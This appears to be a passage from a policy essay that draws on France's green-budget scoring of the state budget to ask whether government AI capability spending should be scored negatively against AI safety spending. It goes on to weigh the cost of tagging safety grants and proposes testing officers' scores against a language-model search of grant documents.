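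An early edition of France's report on the environmental impact of the state budget, summarised in *Synthèse du rapport sur l'impact environnemental du budget de l'Etat*, rated €38.1 billion as favourable, €4.7 billion as mixed and €10 billion as unfavourable. A list of green projects would leave out the unfavourable amount. Changes in that amount don't necessarily reflect changes in environmental policy. Institut Avant-garde (2025), a French think tank, reports that it fell from €26.1 billion in 2023 to €8.1 billion in 2025. The 2023 figure was high because the government was helping households with energy bills.

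Counting mixed spending as favourable can inflate the favourable total. The Direction générale du Trésor, the French treasury, announced €45.8 billion of favourable spending in the 2026 budget bill, but that figure includes mixed items. The early edition counted €32 billion of France's €100 billion recovery plan as favourable, including €5.2 billion of mixed spending, and rated nothing in the plan as unfavourable.

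What counts as neutral is also disputed, even though the method includes a negative score. Climate Bonds Initiative, which promotes green investment, wants the government to reassess the neutral category urgently. In an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, opposition members accused the government of moving neutral spending into the green category by changing its method. They contrasted an official figure of €19.9 billion of harmful spending in 2023 with an estimate of €67 billion from the campaign network Réseau Action Climat. The official figure is lower than the one Institut Avant-garde gives for the same year, perhaps because of a later revision or a different scope.

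### Could capability be a negative score?

A similar score for AI capability research would show whether a government that funds safety is also speeding up the technology it worries about. The case for this score is strongest for general-purpose models. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models contained more knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so funding capability research can increase the danger that safety spending is meant to reduce.

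But capability spending isn't always harmful. If everything outside safety in the invented portfolio counted as negative, the ministry would have 15 million of safety spending and 85 million of harmful spending. The 85 million would include software for finding tumours and forecasting harvests, which governments fund because they want the capability.

Restricting the negative score to general-purpose AI avoids that result but makes the total depend on how officials classify shared infrastructure. The portfolio's general-purpose model costs 13 million, excluding its alignment task, and the computing facility, which could serve any kind of research, costs 50 million. The negative total would be 63 million if officials counted the facility and 13 million if they didn't, and they would have an incentive to leave it out.

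Publishing the amount spent on general-purpose capability next to the safety amount would give readers most of the same information as subtracting it. People who think more capable AI is dangerous in itself could compare the two, and others could ignore the comparison. The ministry should not subtract one amount from the other, since a million spent on capability doesn't cancel a million spent on safety. It should also list shared facilities separately.

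### Whether the marker is worth the cost

Scoring and auditing would take little staff time. If officials spent 15 minutes scoring each of 1,000 grants and auditors spent half an hour on each of 267, the work would take about 384 hours, or ten weeks for one person. The bigger risk is that people trust the marker's total too much because it looks precise, or that agencies stop tagging when asked for evidence, as happened with climate tags in the Philippines.

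The largest safety programmes are easy to find by name, but much of the research happens elsewhere. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a verified link to a listed safety organisation or funder for only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. The paper acknowledges that it missed some links, but a count of well-known programmes would still leave out a lot of safety research.

Even without a marker, a language model could find many of those projects in texts that funders already hold. It would lack only the grant officer's knowledge of a project's purpose and budget.

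A ministry could test whether that knowledge is worth collecting. For one year, officers would score every grant while a separate team searched the same grants with a model and read the matches. If the two totals were close after an audit, the ministry could drop the marker and repeat the search each year. If the officers found substantial safety spending the search had missed, or gave amounts the team could not work out from the documents, the ministry would have good reason to keep the marker.
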